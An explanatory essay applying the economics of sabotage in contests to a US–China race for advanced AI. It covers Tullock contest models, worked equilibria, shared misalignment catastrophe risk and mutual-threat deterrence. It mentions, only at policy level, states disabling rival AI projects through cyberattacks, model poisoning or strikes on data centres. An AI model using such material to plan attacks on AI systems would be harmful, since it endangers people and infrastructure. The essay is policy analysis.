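# Sabotage contests and threats to disable a rival's risky AI project

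## Contests, sabotage and a danger shared by all contestants

Two states racing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) can each put money, computer chips and engineers into their own project. Each can also spend resources on damaging the other's project, for instance by breaking into the rival's network and corrupting the training of its AI system or, at the extreme, by bombing the data centres that house the chips. Economists have studied such choices since the 1980s as sabotage in contests, mostly in offices and sports. Unlike a contest for promotion, the AI race might itself cause a disaster that hits both sides, so attacking the rival's project could make the attacker safer as well as put it ahead, though it could also start a war.

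Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes an American narrative in which the race has already begun. In 2024 a commission that reports to Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall and his co-authors also judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, so the idea that both states are racing to build it is partly an assumption.

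The largest prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. It is unclear whether AI could deliver one. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the holder would need to reduce the expected harm from a rival's nuclear retaliation below a disastrous level, which is technically very demanding. But a rival's government may fear such a lead, and act on that fear, long before anyone knows whether the lead is possible.

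### The simplest contest

A contest, in the economist's sense, is a competition in which every participant spends resources it cannot recover, to raise its chance of a prize. The loser does not get its money back. Patent races, lawsuits, lobbying and wars all fit the description, as Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, note in their survey of the field. To analyse a contest one needs a contest success function, the rule that turns the contestants' efforts into their probabilities of winning. The simplest for two contestants is

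p1 = e1 / (e1 + e2)

where e1 and e2 are the efforts of state 1 and state 2, and p1 is the probability that state 1 wins. It works like a raffle in which each unit of effort buys one ticket. If state 1 spends 30 and state 2 spends 10, state 1 wins with probability 3/4.

*Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024) traces the family of rules that includes the raffle to the economist Gordon Tullock. The general rule raises each contestant's effort to a fixed power before taking the ratio. A power of 0 makes the outcome pure luck, a power of 1 gives the raffle, and as the power grows without limit, the bigger spender becomes certain to win. Nobody has measured which power best describes an AI race.

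An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no contestant can gain by changing its own choice alone. It is a prediction of what self-interested contestants will do, and the outcome can be bad for all of them. Suppose two states compete for a prize worth 100 to each, and a unit of effort costs 1. If both spend 5, each has an even chance of winning and nets 45 on average. But a state that expects its rival to stay at 5 does better by spending 17, which raises its chance of winning to about 77 per cent and its average net gain to about 60. The rival has the same incentive to spend more. The equilibrium is for both to spend 25, where each still wins half the time but nets an average of 25 instead of 45.

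Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee report that laboratory subjects in raffle-type contests usually spend more than the equilibrium amount. Proposed explanations include mistakes, enjoyment of winning and a wish to come out ahead of the others. It is hard to know how far these results apply to governments.

### Sabotage, punishment, cheating and spite

Sabotage means deliberately using resources to damage a rival's performance instead of improving one's own. It makes sense in a contest because the probabilities of winning add up to one, so whatever lowers the rival's chance raises one's own. Gross effort is what a contestant puts into racing, and effective effort is what remains of it after rivals' sabotage.

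Say both states spend 20 in the raffle contest. State 1 then sabotages its rival and halves the rival's effective effort to 10. State 1's chance of winning goes from 1/2 to 2/3. To reach 2/3 by honest work it would have had to double its own effort to 40. If the sabotage costs less than those 20 extra units, it is the cheaper route to the same odds, at least until the rival responds. (How two contestants divide their effort when both can sabotage is a harder problem, and a separate one.)

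Chowdhury and Gürtler credit the economists Dye (1984) and Lazear (1989) with first accounting for sabotage in contests. Dye's *The Trouble with Tournaments* is a short critique of schemes that pay workers by rank. Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* argues that workers cooperate less when their rewards depend on comparison with colleagues, and that a firm can reduce the harm by narrowing the pay gap between winners and losers. The same reasoning applies to states, which have more to gain from sabotaging a rival when the gap between winning and losing is larger.

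Real cases of sabotage can be brazen. In the 1890s, the owner of the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen who sold nothing and instead followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop, talking customers into cancelling their orders.

Several other kinds of behaviour look similar, and Chowdhury and Gürtler separate them by motive and target:

- Punishment answers a breach of a norm, or a sense of unfairness, and the punisher often expects no material benefit.
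- Spite, which they call nastiness, also harms someone else without any need for gain.
- Cheating usually means illegally distorting one's own performance, as a doped athlete does. It overlaps with sabotage when the illegal act harms the opponent. Their example is the claim that the boxer Sonny Liston put an irritant on his gloves in a title fight against Muhammad Ali.

The distinction between sabotage and punishment is the most important one for AI and the easiest to blur. Chowdhury and Gürtler observe that a powerful party can bend a subjective norm in its own favour, as Burma's military rulers did when they "punished" the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi with house arrest. A state might likewise declare a red line, a development or act that will trigger an attack, just beyond its rival's current progress. It would then appear to be enforcing a safety norm while improving its own chances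 of winning.

Sabotage in an ordinary contest is mostly waste. It uses up resources and destroys useful work. Contestants who expect sabotage also put in less effort, which is known as the discouragement effect. Employers dislike this effect, but Chowdhury and Gürtler note that it can be beneficial when the effort itself does no good, as when employees compete for promotion by flattering or bribing the boss. In an AI race, some of the effort might be worse than useless because it raises the chance of a disaster.

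### A disaster that hits every contestant

Shared catastrophe risk is the probability that the race causes a disaster that harms all contestants, whichever of them caused it. The usual worry is misalignment, in which a very capable system pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. In an early formal model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), several teams compete for the highest score, and the probability of disaster depends on how much care the winner took. A disaster reduces every team's payoff to zero, according to the summary in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). Each team can improve its score by cutting safety, which gives its rivals reason to do the same.

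A contestant may cut safety even when the disaster would hit it too, partly because it counts only its own share of the damage. Suppose that by rushing, state 1 raises the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of damage to each state. Rushing then adds 10 units of expected damage to each state. State 1 weighs its own 10 against its better odds of winning and ignores the 10 that fall on state 2, which are half of the total. The neglected share is larger still when countries outside the race are included.

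Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a contestant may neglect even its own share. In his model the first state to deploy AGI pays a cost I and, with probability π, the system is safe and yields a prize V. With probability 1 − π it causes a disaster that costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

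The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. If V = 100, D = 1,000, I = 10 and π = 0.9, the leader expects to lose 20 and the follower expects to lose 100. Leading is better than following, even though both states would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of such cases the "suicide region" and shows that it widens as D grows.

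The algebra is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you do not, and with the same probability of disaster. If the rival would hold back too, waiting is worth 0 instead of −100, and the size of the disaster matters again. Tan acknowledges the contrast with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice before the race begins, in which mutual restraint can be stable when the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. So contestants ignore the danger completely only in the limiting case where neither side believes it can stop the race, though they may partly neglect it under much weaker assumptions.

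*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which competing firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of competitors, the firms in the model keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they are in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

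### Two motives for damaging a rival's project

Once the danger is shared, a state has two reasons to sabotage a rival: to win the prize and to prevent the disaster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use both in their case for deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state has grounds to interfere either way, because a rival that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, and a rival that keeps control of a sufficiently powerful AI threatens the survival of its peers.

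Tan's model can be used to estimate the disaster-averting motive for sabotage, although Tan uses it to explain why states deploy early. Suppose a state believes its own system would be safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.8. If the loss from a disaster, D, is 1,000, ensuring that its own project finishes first reduces the state's expected loss by 100, which is D times the difference in safety. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". If the state could stop the rival and also refrain from building, it would avoid the whole expected loss of 200 from the rival's project. A state motivated only by fear of disaster should therefore be willing to slow its own project as well. A state that disables its rival and then speeds up its own project probably wants the prize or is very confident in its own engineers. Both sides can have that confidence at once, and at least one of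 them may be wrong.

The victim cannot directly observe the attacker's motive, but how it can respond depends on that motive. If the attacker fears a disaster, the victim could make its project safer and let others check, but this would not protect it from a rival that simply wants to win.

### Acts, threats and the timing of an attack

In the economic models, contestants spend resources sabotaging each other, but a threat that succeeds doesn't have to be carried out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which states restrain each other's AI development through sabotage or the threat of it. Attacks could escalate from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. States might escalate in this way, or the prospect of escalation might lead them to restrain their own development. The best-known proposal of this kind, which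 Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on the threat of sabotage.

A threat deters only if the target believes that it will be attacked if it crosses a line and left alone if it does not. A state that sabotages in order to win has no reason to spare a rival that stays behind the line. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* illustrates this problem by modelling the United States and China in a one-shot game, in which mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

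Laboratory evidence on threats is mixed. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite experiments in which the prospect of retaliation deterred players from sabotage. They also cite one in which players could retaliate against retaliation, and the destruction escalated.

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment does so by threatening harm afterwards. Nuclear deterrence relies on punishment, since the attacker may well destroy its target but would lose its own cities in return. A threat to disable an AI project is mainly denial, because the project's owner would spend the money and get no superintelligence. Denial requires an attack that works. An attack meant as punishment only has to hurt, but the party being deterred must believe that its victim would retaliate even after the damage is done.

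The danger of a shared catastrophe does not deter states in an AI race the way retaliation deters a nuclear first strike, a comparison Tan makes. In the earlier numbers, an expected payoff of −20 makes a first strike unattractive if holding back means peace, worth 0, but the same payoff is attractive if holding back means losing 100 to a rival who went ahead. A state can avoid nuclear retaliation by not striking first, whereas its restraint in an AI race may avoid nothing. A threat of sabotage would have to supply a penalty that the state could avoid by holding back.

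Attacks also differ in their timing. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from growing stronger later, while a state attacks pre-emptively when it expects the rival to strike at any moment. (Tan uses "preemption" to mean deploying one's own AI before the rival does.) Disabling an unfinished AI project is normally preventive, and the idea has precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Pre-emption becomes a risk in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues warn that worries about an AI-enabled first strike, even unfounded ones, could make states quick to attack.

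People disagree about how likely a preventive attack over AI is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of opinion and work by Zachary Burdette and co-authors at the low end. People also disagree about the merits of threatening such an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says a regime of mutual threats is probably safer than an international arms race, but warns that states could still build misaligned systems under it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war.

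These positions differ on how to weigh a lower risk of AI catastrophe against a higher risk of war. Suppose the threat of sabotage cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 10 per cent to 6 per cent, but adds a 3 per cent chance of a war that would not otherwise have happened. If the war would be as bad as the catastrophe, the threat lowers the total risk by one percentage point. If it added a 5 per cent chance of war instead, it would raise the total risk by one point. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones.

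## How contestants divide their effort between racing and sabotage

In an ordinary contest, where the worst outcome is losing, a contestant deciding between racing and sabotage has to compare what one more unit of each would cost with what it would add to the chance of winning. Chowdhury and Gürtler write a contestant's expected payoff as

π = w + p(e, s)Δw − c(e, s)

where w is what a loser receives and Δw, the prize spread, is how much more the winner receives. The probability of winning, p, depends on everyone's effort e and everyone's sabotage s, while the cost c depends only on the contestant's own.

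Suppose the prize spread is 100 and one more unit of sabotage would raise the probability of winning by 2 percentage points. That unit is worth 2, so the contestant should buy it if it costs less than 2. Further units usually bring in less or cost more, and the contestant stops where gain and cost are equal:

(∂p/∂s)Δw = ∂c/∂s

Here ∂p/∂s is the change in p per small unit of extra sabotage when nothing else changes. The same condition holds for effort, with e in place of s. If even the first unit of sabotage would lower the contestant's net payoff, the contestant does none.

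A larger prize spread encourages both honest effort and sabotage, so Lazear's remedy of a narrower pay gap gives the employer less sabotage but also less work. The incentive to sabotage also depends on the contest success function. Beviá and Corchón (2024) note in *Sabotage* that contests highly responsive to effort can create a strong incentive for sabotage, so there is a trade-off between rewarding merit and limiting sabotage.

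Chowdhury and Gürtler include in the cost of sabotage the effort of carrying it out, the effort of hiding it, and the punishment if someone detects it. If a unit of sabotage costs 5 to carry out and brings a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 50, its expected cost is 10. At least for a contestant that cares only about averages, doubling the penalty then deters as well as doubling the chance of detection. For a state, the penalty might be sanctions or retaliation, and the chance of detection depends on whether the victim can trace the attack.

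Sabotage over a computer network can take very little effort. *Sabotage in Contests: An Overview* (Amegashie, 2013) repeats a story about a man who won a promotion after he broke into his office's messaging system, read everyone's memos and tampered with the shared software and his colleagues' appointment calendars.

### A worked example

Two states compete for a prize worth V, and the loser gets nothing. If state 2 commits s2 units of sabotage, state 1's gross effort e1 shrinks to an effective effort of

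y1 = e1/(1 + s2)

so one unit of sabotage halves the victim's work and four units leave a fifth of it. The raffle rule now applies to effective effort, p1 = y1/(y1 + y2). Each state pays e + ks, where k is the price of a unit of sabotage. Substituting and rearranging gives

p1 = e1(1 + s1) / [e1(1 + s1) + e2(1 + s2)]

State 1's sabotage therefore works like a multiplier on its own effort. *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues, converts two-player contests of this type into a standard Tullock contest with a more complicated cost function, and proves that there is exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

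Suppose both states choose the same amounts, so that each wins half the time. Raising either e1 or 1 + s1 by 1 per cent then adds a quarter of a percentage point to state 1's chance of winning. Per unit, that is 1/(4e) for effort and 1/(4(1 + s)) for sabotage. Multiply each by V, set the results equal to the prices (1 for effort, k for sabotage), and the equilibrium is

e = V/4 and 1 + s = V/(4k)

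This holds when V is above 4k. For a smaller prize, sabotage isn't worth its price and the states only race.

With V = 100 and k = 5, each state spends 25 on racing and 20 on four units of sabotage. The table compares this equilibrium with two other situations.

| Situation | Gross effort | Sabotage | Effective effort | Chance of winning | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither sabotages (each state) | 25 | 0 | 25 | 1/2 | 25 |
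| Only state 1 sabotages: state 1 | 25 | 2 | 25 | 3/4 | 40 |
| Only state 1 sabotages: state 2 | 25 | 0 | 8.3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both sabotage, in equilibrium (each state) | 25 | 4 | 5 | 1/2 | 5 |

If neither state sabotages, each nets 25. But state 1 could raise its net gain to 40 by spending 10 on two units of sabotage, and state 2 has the same incentive. When both sabotage, they end up with 5 each and the same odds they had at the start.

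Each state's net gain in this equilibrium equals k, however large the prize is. If the prize doubles to 200, each state spends 50 on racing and 45 on nine units of sabotage, which again leaves 5. A higher price of sabotage helps both states. If an expected penalty raises k from 5 to 10, sabotage falls from 4 units to 1.5 and each state's net gain rises to 10, even though both are now paying penalties. At a price of 25 or more, the sabotage stops. The exact equality between net gain and k is specific to this formula, but it illustrates why two rivals might both want sabotage to be expensive, including their own.

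Luck matters more, and spending less, if the contest success function raises effective effort to the power 1/2 instead of 1. The equilibrium then has 12.5 units of effort and 1.5 units of sabotage, and each state nets 30. Beviá and Corchón describe the same trade-off from the opposite direction.

### When sabotage discourages effort

Each side's gross effort in the example stays at 25 whether or not sabotage is possible. When both sides sabotage, each reduces the other's work in the same proportion, so an extra unit of effort raises the probability of winning by as much as it did before. The discouragement effect appears if only one side can sabotage. Suppose state 2 expects two units of sabotage and cannot sabotage in return, while state 1 keeps its racing effort at 25. State 2's best response is to cut its own effort from 25 to about 12, because two thirds of that effort will be wasted.

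Other formulas produce discouragement even when the two sides are equal. In the model in Amegashie's 2013 overview, a contestant's output is its own effort minus its rival's sabotage, plus luck, and its cost depends on the sum of its effort and sabotage. A unit of sabotage therefore increases a contestant's margin over its rival as much as a unit of effort does, at the same cost. The equilibrium determines only the sum of effort and sabotage, which equals the effort each contestant would make if sabotage were impossible. If that sum is 20 units and each contestant puts 8 into sabotage, each has 12 left for effort, and its rival's sabotage destroys 8 of those.

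In *Productive versus destructive efforts in contests* (Amegashie, 2012), contestants choose sabotage first and effort second, and sabotage raises the rival's cost of effort. Below a certain prize, there is no sabotage and effort grows with the prize. Above it, effort stays flat and only sabotage grows. In the worked example, effective effort follows the same pattern, staying at 5 for any prize above 20. Beyond that point, a bigger prize makes both states spend more, but the extra sabotage cancels all of the extra work.

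But the threat of sabotage doesn't always discourage effort. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, finds that the possibility of sabotage may increase the effort that lobbyists put into their own case. *Sabotage in Team Contests* reports that the discouraging effect vanishes for some players when teams compete. A state that fears sabotage may therefore invest just as much in AI and achieve less, in which case an outsider who tracks only its spending would see no change.

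### Who attacks whom

With two contestants, each has only one possible target. With three or more, the usual prediction is that the strongest contestant attracts the most sabotage. The economist Martin Shubik described the logic in 1954 using a three-way duel. Suppose the shooters hit their targets 90, 70 and 50 per cent of the time, all fire at once, and each aims at the more accurate of the other two. The best shot has a 15 per cent chance of surviving the first volley and the second best has a 10 per cent chance, while the worst always survives because nobody aims at him.

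Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, proves that contestants sabotage stronger rivals more when there are at least three contestants and they know each other's abilities. Sabotaging one rival helps a contestant only if the contestant also beats all the others. A contestant that damages the strong rival has a decent chance against the weak ones. If it damages a weak rival instead, the strong one will probably still win.

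If one rival is more likely to win than another and both are equally easy to sabotage, everyone else gains by shifting sabotage towards the likelier winner. In the simplest version of Münster's model, where each unit of sabotage destroys a fixed amount of output, this continues until all contestants have the same chance of winning, even if their abilities are quite different. The ablest contestants may then expect to gain less than the others and stay out, which leaves one of the least able to win. Chances are exactly equal only in an equilibrium where everybody sabotages everybody. When abilities are too far apart for that equilibrium to hold, sabotage still makes the chances more equal.

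The result also depends on how damage accumulates. In the model in Chen's *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (2003), each further attack on the same victim does less harm. More productive workers still attract more sabotage, but Münster points out that the contestant with the highest expected output is not always the main target, and that contestants' chances of winning need not become equal. Münster also finds that contestants who are easier to sabotage are sabotaged more and win less often, which suggests that a leading AI project with poor security would be a tempting target because of both its lead and its vulnerability.

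Chowdhury and Gürtler summarise work by Gürtler and Münster (2010) on contests with several rounds, in which contestants hold back early because whoever takes the lead will be sabotaged later. In a 2013 model, Gürtler and Münster also assume that being sabotaged is painful in itself. Contestants may then help their rivals early on, or even sabotage themselves. These results hold only while the lead can still be overturned, because otherwise sabotage can't change the winner and rivals have no reason to attempt it. A leading state could therefore avoid attack by slowing down, concealing its progress or getting so far ahead that attack becomes pointless, but the theory alone doesn't determine which it would choose.

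There are several exceptions to the rule that the strongest contestant is the target:

- In a multi-round contest, Gürtler and Münster (2010) find that players may attack weak rivals early to eliminate them.
- In a contest between two teams, Gürtler (2008) finds that it can be best to direct all sabotage at the other team's weakest member. His argument needs the members' contributions to complement each other and to have diminishing returns. An AI project that needs chips, electricity and engineers all at once might be similar.
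- If there are several winners and only one loser, contestants mainly want to avoid coming last. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, show that multiple prizes can redirect sabotage towards weaker opponents and so improve the odds that an able contestant wins.
- Amegashie and Runkel (2005), in *Sabotaging Potential Rivals*, study a knockout tournament in which players can interfere in the other semi-final. In one equilibrium only the ablest player does so, since it has the most to gain from meeting a weak opponent in the final.

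The stronger of two contestants does not necessarily face more sabotage. Deutscher and co-authors (2013) predict that it will, because the weaker side gains less from honest effort and substitutes sabotage for it. Liu and colleagues find that it need not when sabotage is multiplicative, and that sabotage can be more intense when the two sides are close in productivity. In the worked example, if state 2's engineers were 10 per cent less productive, the two states would still sabotage each other equally, but very slightly less than before.

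### Bystanders who gain from someone else's sabotage

Working harder improves a contestant's odds against everyone, whereas sabotaging one rival also helps all the other rivals, who contribute no effort to it. Konrad concludes that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon. Under the raffle rule, its value falls quickly as the number of contestants grows. Suppose all contestants start with equal effort, and one of them can either double its own effort or halve the effective effort of a single rival. The figures below give the resulting increase in its chance of winning, in percentage points.

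| Number of contestants | Doubling own effort | Halving one rival's effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 0.5 |

With three contestants, the bystander also gains 6.7 points without doing any of the sabotage, so each of the target's rivals would prefer to leave it to the other. States therefore have the strongest reason to attack when only two are racing. If the United States disabled a Chinese project while a third country had a serious project of its own, the third country would get part of the benefit without taking any of the risk.

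Contestants can free-ride on each other's sabotage only if it hits one rival at a time. In an experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008), cited by Chowdhury and Gürtler, each act of sabotage reduced the output of all opponents, and the number of contestants made no difference. An attack on something every rival needs, such as a shared chip supplier, would be closer to that case.

Similar free-riding can occur inside a group. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, consider regions that compete to host an airport that some of their residents oppose. Residents can lobby for their region's bid or sabotage it. In the equilibrium with sabotage, only the resident with the most to lose in each region acts, and the other opponents free-ride.

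Willingness to sabotage is not always an advantage. In *When sabotage fails*, Klunover (2021) models a two-stage knockout tournament with four players, only some of whom are willing to sabotage. Under certain conditions, the players who refuse are more likely to win. In another special case, from Chung's *Target Setting in Contests with Sabotage*, two contestants first choose how large a prize to aim for, and a larger prize makes productive effort more burdensome. In equilibrium, neither sabotages the other. States also choose how ambitious their AI projects are, but their prizes are probably not as separate as this model requires.

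### Laboratory evidence

Sabotage is usually secret, so much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers can observe it. Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2004), in *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests*, put 90 students at the University of Bonn into fixed groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round, players first decided whether to raise each opponent's cost of effort. The instructions avoided the word "sabotage" and asked players to give each opponent an "A" or a "B". After seeing the resulting costs, players chose an effort level from 0 to 300. The winner was then decided by a wheel of fortune, on which each player's slice was proportional to their effort. The winner received 1,500 units of laboratory money and each loser 500, while each act of sabotage cost only 5 units.

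In theory, selfish players would sabotage every opponent in every round. In groups of three equally able players, players did so only 48 per cent of the time. Even in the most hostile type of group, everyone sabotaged everyone in just 12 per cent of the contests. Players also worked harder than predicted, choosing an average effort of 123 in the equal groups rather than 79. Some extra effort made sense because there was less sabotage than predicted, but players worked harder than even that would justify.

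In some groups one player, the favourite, had lower costs than the other two, the underdogs. These groups provide fairly good evidence that players target the strongest. The favourite suffered 74 per cent of the possible attacks and the underdogs 58 per cent, partly because the favourite attacked less often than the underdogs did. Each underdog attacked the favourite 74 per cent of the time and the other underdog 67 per cent. That difference is too small to confirm the researchers' prediction that the underdogs would ally against the favourite. Despite the sabotage, the favourite won more often, with 43 per cent of the contests to each underdog's 28 per cent.

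When a group had two favourites instead of one, the underdog attacked each of them only 50 per cent of the time, which Harbring and colleagues interpret as resignation. Some underdogs instead worked harder the more they were sabotaged, to the point of spending more than the prize was worth. This was not typical, but a government that hopes to discourage a rival by sabotage should probably worry about it. In further sessions, where players learned who had sabotaged them, there was less sabotage, and much of it looked like retaliation.

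Other experiments support the basic predictions about prizes and effort. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's *Sabotage in Tournaments*, participants in repeated tournaments worked harder and sabotaged more when the gap between the winner's and losers' wages was wider. They sabotaged less when the destructive option was called "sabotage", and when the employer and workers communicated and agreed on flat wages in return for more output.

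Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) looked for the discouragement effect using a real clerical task. Colleagues then privately evaluated the quantity and quality of each subject's work, and could under-report it without penalty. Subjects did under-report their colleagues' output, and those who expected this to happen to them worked less.

People can compete and sabotage each other even without a monetary prize. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) paid their subjects a fixed wage regardless of performance. Telling subjects how they ranked made them work significantly harder. When subjects could also pay to damage others' results, effort fell significantly below the level seen with rankings alone, partly because people anticipated the sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler conclude that sabotage may occur whenever people can see a ranking, even if nothing material depends on it. If national prestige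 works in a similar way, reducing the economic or military prize of AI would not remove the whole motive to race and sabotage.

The closest test of how sabotage affects early leaders is a three-person contest over several rounds by Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013). Players who entered the final round in front attracted more sabotage, and players put in less effort early on because they expected this. When the experimenters concealed the intermediate standings, early effort recovered. Concealment may protect a leading AI project in the same way, although a rival with spies has more ways to find out who is ahead than a student in a laboratory does.

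### Evidence from sport and online contests

Sport provides better data than offices do because referees record fouls. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) studied 1,422 fights at the judo world championships of 2007 and 2009. Between those tournaments, the sport's governing body changed the rules so that a fighter could commit one prohibited defensive act without a penalty. The number of such acts rose considerably, as the theory predicts when the penalty for sabotage falls. Lower-ranked fighters committed more of them, and higher-ranked fighters were more often the victims. The study covers only one tournament before the change and one after, so some of the increase could have other causes.

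In the mid-1990s the Spanish football league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, which allows a test of whether larger prizes increase sabotage. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that teams responded by fielding more attackers and more defenders and by committing more fouls. The fouls are the more convincing sign of sabotage, because defending is a normal part of football. Del Corral and co-authors found that teams in the lead became more likely to have a player sent off after the change. This fits the idea that sabotage increases with the prize, but is harder to reconcile with the idea that sabotage comes mainly from the weaker side.

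Brown and Chowdhury examined 9,646 British horse races from 2010. That year, officials considered 2,564 alleged cases of interference, such as bumping another horse, and upheld 847. Interference was substantially more common in handicap races, where better horses carry extra weight to make the contest more even. If states behave similarly, sabotage would be more tempting when two AI projects are nearly level than when one is far ahead, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' result for close contests.

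The largest data set comes from online design and idea contests where participants rate each other's entries. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2019), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents*, analysed more than 38 million ratings by about 75,000 people in 511 contests. They estimate that strategic rating, meaning rating to sabotage others or promote oneself, might have influenced the outcome of up to 12 per cent of all contests and 25 per cent of close ones. A dishonest rating takes almost no effort, so a tiny benefit can be enough to motivate it, even though free-riding should have made sabotage rare in contests with so many participants.

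Weaker participants in these contests mostly promoted themselves, unlike the judo fighters. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) gives an example with a $5,000 prize, 10 strong contestants and 30 weak ones. When an act of sabotage costs between 6 and 23 cents, the strong contestants sabotage each other and the weak ones sabotage nobody. A weak participant in a crowd has almost no chance of winning even if one strong rival is eliminated, whereas a judo fighter has only one opponent. The AI race looks more like judo, at least if only two states have a realistic chance of winning.

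It is hard to say how much of this evidence applies to states. Students, footballers and judo fighters tend to sabotage more when the prize is larger and less when they stand to lose more by it, and governments seem likely to do the same. We can learn little from these studies about how much sabotage governments would choose. A student who chose "B" risked a few cents, and Harbring and colleagues' subjects were reluctant to do even that. A government has advisers, and may feel less guilt about a foreign laboratory than a student does about someone in the next cubicle. It also has much more to lose if the victim responds with force.

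The biggest difference is that rival states have no organiser above them. Most remedies in this literature depend on an organiser who can narrow the prize gap, disqualify offenders or hide the standings, and Chowdhury and Gürtler note that a war has none. Between states, the victim and its allies have to impose much of the penalty for sabotage. The victim can also defend itself. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a survey in which American firms spent between 8 and 24 per cent of their information technology budgets on data security, but they found no studies of how defence changes a contest with sabotage. This is a serious omission for AI, because a state could respond to the threat of sabotage by guarding its data centres better instead of racing less.

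The sabotage models that Chowdhury and Gürtler survey also assume a fixed total probability of winning, usually one, so that somebody always gets the prize. Chowdhury and Gürtler acknowledge that this need not be true of patent races, and it need not be true of AI either. Two states that keep damaging each other's projects might both go without the prize for years, and a state that fears what the winner would build could count that delay as a gain.

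## What sabotage does to a catastrophe risk that everyone bears

Sabotage can do some good when it discourages worthless effort, such as flattering the boss. Another example from Chowdhury and Gürtler is an election in which politicians lie to win votes. Exposing a rival's lies is sabotage because it damages the rival's campaign, but it also informs voters and discourages lying.

Even when effort is wasteful, sabotage is worthwhile only if the prospect of it discourages contestants so much that they save more on effort than they spend on sabotage. In the worked example with a prize of 100, each state spent 25 on racing whether or not sabotage was possible, and a further 20 on sabotage when it was. If the racing was pure waste, sabotage raised the waste from 25 to 45 per state.

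When effort is harmful, by contrast, destroying it does some good even if nobody is discouraged from trying. In the same example, mutual sabotage cut each state's effective effort from 25 to 5. If each unit of effective effort on AI adds to the probability of a catastrophe, that cut greatly reduces the danger. Whether the reduction is worthwhile depends on what the states give up to achieve it and on whether a damaged project is less dangerous than an intact one.

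### Adding a shared danger to the worked example

Economists have modelled both sabotage in contests for a prize and races that can end in a shared disaster, but no published model seems to combine the two. Baik and Lee's model of a contest over an airport comes close, because some residents use sabotage to avoid the prize instead of to win it. But they sabotage their own region's bid, and the airport harms only people in the region that gets it. The following model is therefore an illustration that adds a common danger to the earlier example.

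Effort e, sabotage s, its price k, effective effort y and the chance of winning p all work as before. The new assumption is that the race causes a catastrophe with probability

1 − exp(−h(y1 + y2))

where h sets how dangerous each unit of effective effort is. With h = 0.01, a total of 10 units brings a risk of about 10 per cent, and 50 units a risk of about 39 per cent. After a catastrophe nobody gets the prize, and each state loses a further D. If q is the probability that no catastrophe happens, state 1's expected payoff is

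qp1V − (1 − q)D − e1 − ks1

Suppose both states choose the same amounts. If state 1 raises its effort by 1 per cent, its chance of winning goes up by a quarter of a percentage point, as before, but the danger goes up too. A catastrophe would cost state 1 an even chance of the prize and a further D, so write L = V/2 + D. The best level of effort is where the gain, net of the extra danger, equals the cost:

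e = q(V/4 − hyL)

Sabotage improves state 1's odds in the same way, but it lowers the danger instead of raising it, so the loss L enters with a plus sign:

k(1 + s) = q(V/4 + hyL)

Dividing the first equation by the second, and using y = e/(1 + s), gives each state's effective effort in equilibrium:

y = k(V/4 − hyL)/(V/4 + hyL)

(Since y appears on both sides, this is a quadratic equation.) Shared danger weakens the motive to race (the minus sign) and strengthens the motive to sabotage (the plus sign). If h = 0, both terms are zero and y = k, as in the example without catastrophe.

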